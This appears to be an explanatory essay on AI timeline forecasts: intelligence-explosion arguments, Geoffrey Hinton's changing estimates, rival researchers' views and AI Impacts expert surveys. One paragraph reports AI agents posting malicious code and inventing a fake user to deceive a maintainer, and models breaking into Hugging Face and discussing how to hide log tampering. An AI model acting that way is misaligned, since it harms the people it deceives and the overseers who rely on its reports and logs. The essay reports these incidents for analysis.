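# Steady trend or intelligence explosion: how Geoffrey Hinton, AI researchers and forecasters expect AI to pass human ability

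## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do mental work, such as writing programs, proving theorems and answering questions. These systems have improved quickly since about 2012, and they now do a growing share of the research on improving them. AI researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress. Some expect AI to keep improving at about the rate measured so far. Others expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

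Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. His estimates of when AI will overtake people have changed a lot. He also co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which contrasts such an explosion with the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years".

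### Three questions that people run together

A headline about superhuman AI arriving by some year may concern any of three questions: when AI will match people, how fast it will improve after that, and how much the world will then change. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. Someone could, without contradiction, expect human-level AI by 2030 followed by slow improvement and a modest effect on the economy, while someone else expects it in 2050 but thinks it will surpass every human expert within a year.

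When AI will match human ability depends on how matching is defined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though the exact threshold varies by study. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent who takes both definitions literally should expect HLMI later than AGI, since the last few tasks may take years longer to automate.

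Real systems also have very uneven abilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that by October 2025 AI systems outscored human experts on a test of doctoral-level science questions but still lagged people at continual learning and physical tasks. Some researchers would not accept any list of mastered tasks as proof. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

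The next stage after AI matches human ability would be superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined this as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. An AI that can replace a typical office worker would still be far less capable than one that outthinks the best scientists at everything. Progress from the first to the second might take months or decades, or might never happen.

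How much such AI would change the world is a separate question. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) imagined a scientific community a hundred times the size of the human one, and asked readers to picture relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers, space travel and the computer all arriving in a single year. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, are more cautious. They grant that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, somebody has to build supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators have their own procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise discuss human-level AI, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" under separate headings.

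The three questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to another. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI fully automates, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work AI companies know best. If so, the acceleration could start well before AI matches people at everything else, and would make AI reach that point sooner. A forecaster who reads a date for AGI off a trend line is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that progress will stay on that trend until then.

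### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
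3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so the process repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

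The first three steps are hard to fault. If a machine beats everybody at every intellectual activity, it beats them at designing machines. The weak point is the move from repetition to explosion, because each new machine may be only slightly better than the last, or may take a long time to arrive. If the first redesign brings a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on forever, all the gains together come to only about 21%. If every redesign brings a large gain but takes twenty years, the progress is impressive, but few people would call it an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is more than his premises support, since they include neither the size of each step nor the time it takes. Most of the modern argument is about those two numbers.

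Good also assumed more than he needed to. A machine only has to be good at AI research to speed up the design of its successors; it doesn't have to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Current versions of the argument start from this weaker premise, so they apply sooner.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of progress continues. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing power that developers use to train the leading AI models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and on these figures it grew more than elevenfold a year. Extrapolating this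 trend means assuming another elevenfold rise next year, and again the year after.

A steady trend can still be fast. Steady growth here means exponential growth, in which the quantity takes the same time to double however large it already is. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. A single drop in the doubling time, say from two years to one, is easy to mistake for an explosion, but if the doubling time then stays at one year, growth is exponential again at a faster rate.

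Ord uses a toy model from Solomonoff to show how far the two kinds of growth diverge. In the model, computers double in speed every two years as long as human researchers do the work. AI programs then take over the research, running on the computers they are improving. After one doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, then a quarter, and so on.

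| Years from the start | Speed, steady trend | Next doubling takes | Speed, with feedback | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 1 | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2 years | 4 | 6 months |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 2 years | 8 | 3 months |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 2 years | 16 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 4 | 2 years | no finite value | – |

After three and a half years, speed has grown about 3.4-fold on the steady trend and 8-fold with feedback. The doubling times with feedback, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, add up to exactly four years, so the model has infinitely many doublings before year four and gives no finite speed at that point.

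The early rows matter as much to the dispute as the late ones. Both columns reach 2 at year two. Before then, the smooth curve through the feedback figures, 4/(4 − *t*) with *t* in years, runs slightly below the steady trend, at 1.33 against 1.41 at year one. An observer who looked only at how far computers had come would have no warning. The warning sign is a fall in the doubling time, which takes several doublings to distinguish from noise.

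Solomonoff's own version was less tidy, and he put dates on it. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the halving time drops to two years once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. He wrote *c* for the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Two equations link them:

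d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

The first equation gives the community's growth as yearly spending, *R*, times what the money buys. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a proportionally faster rate, and the constant *A* is set so that the cost halves every four years when *c* stays at 1. With any positive spending, *c* becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years if the yearly budget would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the entire human community, 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than from the money. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would cost $100 million around 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, that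 put the "infinity point" in the mid-2030s.

He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as one gets close, and he expected instead a research community at least a hundred times larger. Ord doubts that anybody working on the subject expects literally infinite progress. Proponents claim that the feedback curve may fit better than an exponential for a time, possibly a short one, and that AI may become enormously more capable before that period ends. The toy model also leaves out the fact that each doubling of chip performance has taken more researchers and more money than the one before.

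A faster-than-exponential curve can fit data for a long time and then fail. Over most of human history, population grew faster the larger it was. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without incident. It had described the past fairly well, but that did not guarantee it would hold for the next few decades. Extrapolating a steady trend carries the same risk, because exponential growth in the real world also tends to flatten out eventually.

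Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength, at a roughly constant rate. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, as Ord notes, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of AI progress and still disagree on whether it is accelerating if they plot different quantities.

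### Where people stand

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up the debate as it stood in November 2026, though Smith has come to doubt that it is the right one for AI safety. The technology writer Ramez Naam sees no acceleration yet and expects diminishing returns to offset much of what AI adds to research, keeping progress near its trend. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical of an explosion. They do see an acceleration, but find that each further unit of progress takes more to achieve than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects algorithms to improve radically faster once AI is as good at AI research as the best people.

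Others think that progress will slow as the easy improvements run out. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes this path, along with one where progress continues and one where it takes off. Hobbs and colleagues also considered a complete stall, and concluded that they could not rule out any of the four outcomes. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and AI has since moved well past the level at which their stall would have left it, but the other three outcomes remain possible. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research many times with a fixed supply of chips and human labour, using parameters drawn from recent data. An intelligence explosion followed in 49% of the runs.

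## Why Hinton and other researchers shortened their estimates after 2012

In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI would not overtake people for 30 to 50 years or more, and that he no longer thought so. Within days he posted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, "without much confidence". He had just left Google, and Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

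### Hinton's estimates, 2023 to 2026

Hinton's later estimates come from talks and interviews, sometimes in his own words and sometimes in a reporter's paraphrase. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a CBS interview. *Are we creating alien beings?* (dig.watch, 2025) is a transcript of a conference interview, and the magazine Worth covered his talk at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a talk in New York. *AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (Huxiu, 2026) summarises in Chinese a podcast interview, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes what he told the *Guardian* a week later. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) relays in Danish remarks from the *Telegraph* that Hinton made before a European AI summit in Dublin.

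| Date | What Hinton was estimating | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or more | *New York Times* interview |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | His Twitter post |
| April 2025 | AGI | Possibly 10 years or less | Nolan |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence | "My big fear" is 2029 | dig.watch |
| August 2025 | AI that vastly outsmarts people | 5 to 20 years is "a reasonable bet", but perhaps "just a few years" | Worth |
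| Late May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade | Lichtenberg |
| Late May 2026 | AI on Einstein's level | Perhaps within 20 years | Lichtenberg |
| October 2026 | Time left to prepare | One or two years | Huxiu, Constantin |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Maybe within 10 years | Sanganee |

Huxiu explains that Hinton's October 2026 figures refer to the time left for regulation, safety testing and social adaptation, not to when any kind of AI will arrive. They assume that models keep improving quickly and do more of the work on their successors. In the same interview, Hinton said plumbing would probably remain a good job for about ten more years because physical dexterity is still hard for machines. So when he says AI may be smarter than people within ten years, he does not mean better at every task, and his date for HLMI would presumably be later.

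Hinton's estimates have moved less in calendar years than the headlines suggest. His range of five to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043 in May 2023, and 2030 to 2045 in August 2025. His estimates of ten years in April 2025 and November 2026 point to 2035 and 2036. He made one big cut, in early 2023, and since then he has talked more about the near end of the range but has not clearly changed the range. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he now concedes superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, which is as consistent with the 2023 cut as with any later one.

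Hinton contrasted his own estimate of "maybe within 10 years" with AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that it might take 18 months. He called the shorter figure frightening but did not adopt it. The headline on Sanganee's article attributes to a Nobel-winning professor a warning that AI will kill us in three years, but that figure came from Christiano, who spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that week, and Hinton made no such forecast.

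His figures for the risk have also been fairly stable. In the dig.watch transcript he accepts a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity within 20 years, but calls all such numbers "gut feelings". *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in October 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. If the risk is 10% in each decade, it is 19% over 20 years, almost the same as the earlier figure.

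### The image-recognition result of 2012

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and it learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection. In the 1980s Hinton and the psychologist David Rumelhart worked on backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how to change every weight to reduce the network's errors. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, a transcript from shortly after his Nobel Prize, Hinton recalled that the two of them at first thought backpropagation would solve everything. The results disappointed them, and they did not understand why. The design of the units was part of the problem, but "it was mainly scale". The method needed far more connections, data and computing power than anybody had. If they had said that it would work with a network a million times bigger, this would have "sounded like a pathetic excuse".

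In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet made five guesses for each photograph, and all five were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky had written code that ran such networks on graphics chips much more efficiently than anybody else's.

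This affected estimates of timing because it suggested that neural networks were mainly too small, rather than missing some basic idea. Nobody could say when someone would come up with a missing idea, but a forecaster could look at how fast computing power was growing. Hobbs and colleagues found that training compute for the leading models has since grown more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years.

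Even so, Hinton kept his estimate of 30 to 50 years for another decade. AlexNet only recognised objects in photographs, and its success at that task did not show how well the same approach would work for reasoning or conversation.

### Language models

Evidence of how far neural networks would advance came from language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its computing power grow, so a developer could estimate how well a model ten times larger would predict text before paying to train it. But the curve did not show which abilities would come with better predictions, and those abilities surprised even enthusiasts. Hinton told Valence that in 2010 people who believed in neural networks would not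 have expected anything like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, within 14 years. He called it "an expert at everything", though not a very good one.

Hinton has often cited Google's language model PaLM, which in 2022 could explain why a joke was funny. He had long regarded explaining a joke as a milestone, because it seems to require understanding and not just familiar phrases. He also liked to ask GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that their scales of time and energy are very different but both involve a chain reaction, because a compost heap makes heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb makes neutrons faster as it gains more of them.

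Hinton argued that a model has to store a huge amount of knowledge in relatively few weights. It can do so only by finding what different facts have in common, so it learns analogies during training, including some that no person has noticed. The compost example is weak evidence that models find new analogies. GPT-4 had no web access when he asked, but it had been trained on a large part of the web, where somebody may already have made the comparison. The case for shorter estimates doesn't depend on that one answer, because Hinton had expected abilities like these to take much longer, and they came from making a known method bigger.

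### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton also shortened his estimate in early 2023 because he came to think that digital networks may learn better than brains. Hamilton reports that Hinton compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain with the 500 billion to one trillion in the systems behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 nevertheless had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

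In the dig.watch transcript, Hinton explained how copies of a network share what they learn. A company can run many identical copies and give each a different part of the data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and the copies then average these changes, so every copy learns from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's changes wouldn't work in another person's brain. They have to use language, which Hinton estimates carries about 100 bits a sentence. Networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at a time, and even one trillion bits would take ten billion sentences.

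That comparison measures capacity, and much of what the copies exchange is noise or repetition. But if digital networks already have a better method than the brain, there is one less reason to expect a long wait. AI would not need a discovery about how brains learn or networks with a hundred times more connections, as it might if the brain's method were better.

The argument is stronger about how much AI models learn than about how efficiently they learn. GPT-4 knows more than any person partly because it has read more than anyone could. Hinton acknowledged to Valence that people "still learn better from limited data", for reasons that nobody quite understands. The models' weakness here would become a serious obstacle if developers ran out of text.

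In May 2026 Hinton explained why he did not expect a shortage of new data to stop progress. He said a model can reason from its beliefs to a new conclusion, and if this contradicts another belief, it has found a mistake to correct without any new data. He concluded that "these language models can get hugely smarter without a lot more data", and said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed. Lichtenberg also reports that Hinton compared this with AlphaGo, the Go program that far surpassed human experts once it generated its own games. The comparison works well for mathematics, where a program can check a proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that one of the two beliefs is wrong but not which one.

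### Reasoning models, agents and research code

From 2024, developers added reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to Nolan, Hinton said in April 2025 that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, and that the acceleration of agents was particularly scary. On the day of his New York talk in 2026, he was delighted by news that an AI had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply.

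*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, questioned whether reasoning models reason. The researchers gave the models logic puzzles of increasing difficulty and took their failure on the hardest ones as a sign of a basic limit. Hinton told his dig.watch interviewer that this was "entirely the wrong lesson". He argued that if a young adult solved an easy problem, took longer over a harder one and quickly gave up on a very hard one, we would say that this person reasons badly, not that they can't reason. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the models will ever solve the very hard problems. When the interviewer pressed him on that, Hinton said only that it depends how smart they get.

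By October 2026 Hinton had an example from his own work. He had returned to the wake-sleep algorithm, a way of training networks that he had studied 30 years earlier, and discussed a half-formed idea about it with GPT. The model found a problem in the idea and suggested an experiment. It ran the experiment on a small dataset, then on a larger one when he told it to continue, and returned the results within minutes. He said a graduate student would have needed about a week. Huxiu roughly estimates the speed-up at nearly a thousandfold, but this applies to one step of the work. Hinton still chose the question and judged whether the results meant anything.

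Hinton saw from better chatbots that AI was further along than he had thought, but AI that runs experiments could also speed up its own development from there. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to developing its own next version without human help. She was paraphrasing him, and he gave no date in the interview. The September 2026 paper he wrote with Chan and colleagues sets out how such a feedback loop might work.

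### The fog argument

When people ask what AI will be like in ten years, Hinton's standard answer, which he gave to Valence, compares predicting it to driving in fog. On a clear night, the tail lights of the car in front dim with the square of the distance, so they look nine times fainter at three times the distance. In fog, each equal stretch also removes the same fraction of the light that is left. If 100 yards of fog lets through a tenth of the light, 200 yards lets through a hundredth, and 1,000 yards lets through one part in ten billion. A driver who can see clearly at 100 yards expects to see something at 200, but may see nothing.

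In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, Hinton says people can see one or two years ahead, but "whatever happens 10 years in the future is something we can't predict now". He says nobody a decade ago would have predicted today's AI. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes a qualified version of this argument, in which AI "may be growing exponentially".

Exponential growth alone does not produce the fog, though. As long as growth stays steady, a modest mistake about its rate has a small effect on the predicted date of a milestone. Suppose a forecaster thinks effective compute grows tenfold a year, and it really grows twelvefold. The error in the predicted amount of compute compounds, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4 after two years and by a factor of 6 after ten. But the forecaster would expect ten-billionfold growth to take ten years, and it would really take about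 nine years and three months.

The date is uncertain for other reasons. Nobody knows how much effective compute AI needs for a given ability, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million moves the date by six years. The growth rate may also change, because money and chips run short or because AI speeds up the research. These are good reasons to accept Hinton's conclusion, even if the comparison with fog doesn't quite support it.

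This conclusion counts against forecasters who are sure that the present trend will hold until 2036, that an explosion will come by then, or that superhuman AI is 50 years away. It also counts against Hinton when he speaks firmly. At Ai4 he said that we have "maybe five, maybe ten years" before AI surpasses people in most domains, which is more than someone in thick fog can know. His claim that it might happen within ten years is easier to defend, since it only requires that nobody can rule it out. Someone who gives up a confident forecast of 40 years and admits to having no idea should, for that reason alone, think it more likely than before that AI will surpass people within ten years.

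Hinton also takes seriously an old forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2029. In July 2025, Hinton feared that superintelligence would arrive in 2029. If Kurzweil turns out to be about right, he will have predicted the date several decades ahead, but when enough people make long-range forecasts, one may be right by luck.

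His short-term forecasts fit the argument better. In December 2025, he said that AI would improve enough during 2026 to replace workers in many other jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). That forecast covers only the next year, which is within the period he thinks people can predict.

### The radiology forecast

In 2016 Hinton made a well-known prediction that turned out wrong: hospitals would no longer need radiologists within five years, though he recalls adding that it might take ten. He told Valence that he was off by a factor of two or possibly three. By July 2025 he was saying "about a factor of three", and he explained that he had meant only that AI would read scans, with radiologists checking the results, and not that it would take over their work with patients.

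The factor of three is partly a forecast, because AI does not yet read most scans. Three times five years from 2016 gives 2031. When his dig.watch interviewer pointed this out, Hinton said that having got it so wrong once, he would be foolish to claim exactly a factor of three. He had told Valence that in maybe ten years AI would read almost all scans and a doctor would check them. That means about 2034, which is 3.6 times the five years he gave in 2016 but only 1.8 times the ten years he gave then.

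Hinton blames his failed forecast about radiologists partly on the medical profession's conservatism. If he is right, he misjudged how quickly hospitals would adopt AI at least as much as how quickly it would improve. Slow adoption partly excuses a wrong forecast of when AI will match people, but not one of how soon the world will change, and a forecast about the need for radiologists was plainly about how soon the world will change.

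Hinton has erred in both directions. In 2010 he would have put GPT-4 much too far in the future, and in 2016 he predicted automated radiology too soon. These errors are a reason to put wider error bars around his current estimate of ten years, not to multiply it by the same factor and make it thirty.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was harsher about Hinton in September 2026, telling the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Constantin reports that Hinton answered in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Nobody, he said, would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that the idea of rogue AI agents communicating with one another had seemed like science fiction only a few years earlier, but that "it's all happened". Huang's "all" is therefore too strong. Hinton's answer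 is a fair defence of his warnings about risk but a weaker defence of his dates, since "a couple of years to adapt" is fairly specific.

### Bengio and Christiano

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun, shortened his estimate in the same year as Hinton. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. The possibility that it was only five years away worried him most, because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare. In October 2026 he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

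Hinton's and Bengio's views are not fully independent, because the two have worked in the same field for decades, saw the same language models improve at the same time, and have since campaigned together. Their agreement shows that the models surprised people who understood the technology very well, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date.

Christiano helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI under control. In October 2023 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, had a 15% chance of existing by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In November 2026 he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and of "meaningful risks" within six to twelve months, according to Field.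 The two statements aren't directly comparable, because AI might be able to take over without being able to enclose a star, and "high" is not a number. But the later statement concerns much nearer dates.

He offered evidence about how AI systems behave. In a safety test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the code that this was reasonable. Sanganee reports that in another incident, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and discussed how to convince people that they had not tampered with its logs. These cases suggest that capable AI may be hard to control and that agents can already carry out fairly elaborate deceptions. They give little indication of how much more capable AI will be in three years.

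### LeCun and Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, did not shorten his estimates when Hinton did. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that making networks larger would not make their reasoning reliable, and that AI would need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Proofs like the one that delighted Hinton count against the idea that language models were about to stop improving. They don't refute the complaint about reliability, because a mathematician can discard many bad proofs to find a good one, but a hospital can't try many bad treatments on its patients to find one that works.

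Marcus's reply to the New York talk, in June 2026, was on another subject. He rejected Hinton's claim that researchers were creating beings, and wrote that they were creating "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings". Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency goes away if Marcus is right. That may be true for the question of what we owe to AI, but hardly for the question of timing, because a program with no inner life could still beat every mathematician and speed up AI research.

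LeCun's objection is more directly about timing. As the interviewer put it to Hinton in the dig.watch transcript, LeCun argues that language models have no world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict the results of an action. They learn mostly from text, which holds only a small part of what people know about the world, and they can't plan. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. Late in 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI around world models.

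Hinton replied that AI "is improving on all those fronts", including reasoning and the understanding of space. If these abilities keep improving as models grow, LeCun's list describes the AI of 2025 but doesn't limit later systems. If they level off below human ability, further progress will require a new invention, and forecasters can't use the growth of computing power to predict when that will happen.

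LeCun's estimate is not very different from Hinton's, however. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and warned that it could take much longer, as things in AI almost always do. They disagree mainly about whether today's methods can produce it. If LeCun is right, human-level AI could still arrive in the 2030s, but measured progress in language models would be poor evidence for that.

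## What surveys of AI experts have found

Reporters seek out Hinton, Bengio, Christiano, Marcus and LeCun partly because they have strong opinions. Surveys collect answers to the same questions from hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom never talk to a reporter. The best-known result is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts calculated that year from three numbers that each respondent gave, and could reasonably have calculated it in other ways.

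### How a survey turns answers into a date

According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, or 92% of them, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, it offered payment to one group of 1,003 authors but not to another, and after comparing the response rates it offered everyone $50. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

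AI Impacts asked about timing in two formats and gave each respondent one at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, people say how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they say how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The choice of format changes the answers a lot, though it shouldn't matter to someone with settled beliefs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when asked for years and 34 years away when asked for probabilities. Because of the random assignment, the doubling must come from the format and not from differences between the two groups.

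Each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In a hypothetical survey of three people, Ana thinks the milestone has an even chance of arriving within 10 years, Ben within 30 and Carla within 200. For easy arithmetic, each forecast follows the simplest curve in the gamma family, in which the chance that the milestone has still not arrived halves every *h* years, where *h* is 10 for Ana, 30 for Ben and 200 for Carla. The probability that it has arrived within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

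| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 11% | 2% | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| 30 | 88% | 50% | 10% | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 29% | 73% | 90% |
| 350 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The mean reaches 10% after about three and a half years, 50% after 31 years and 90% after almost 350. The early part of the curve depends mostly on Ana's forecast, and the late part almost entirely on Carla's. Something similar happened in the real survey, whose average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years away. The median respondent put that chance five years away in one format and ten years away in the other, so the respondents who expected HLMI soonest had made the average forecast earlier.

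Using the median instead gives Ben's forecast, which reaches 10% after about five years, 50% after 30 and 90% after 100. A third method, averaging the years themselves, gives (10 + 30 + 200)/3, or 80 years. But if Carla had said 2,000 years instead of 200, that average would jump to 680 years, while the date from the mean probabilities would move only from 31 years to 36 and the median would not change. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the third method does badly on real data. For full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the mean number of years to a 50% chance was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

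Adamczewski preferred the median of the probabilities to the mean, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. He was more confident that the gamma curves were a poor choice, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. The overall result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly. The choice between median and mean matters much more, especially for the late dates. With the mean, the probability of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

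### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, a figure that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) takes from Bostrom. Respondents thought superintelligence would follow in less than 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also used the term HLMI, but they meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas AI Impacts means one that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2047 estimate from the 2023 survey is therefore similar to the one from a decade earlier, but it is for a considerably more capable machine.

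AI Impacts has used almost identical questions since 2016, so its own rounds are easier to compare.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait from the survey | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a preliminary date of 2059. It described the expected wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, which contacted some of the 2016 respondents again along with new ones and also gave a date of about 2060.

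The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two venues to six, but researchers from the four new venues gave much the same answers as the others, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027.

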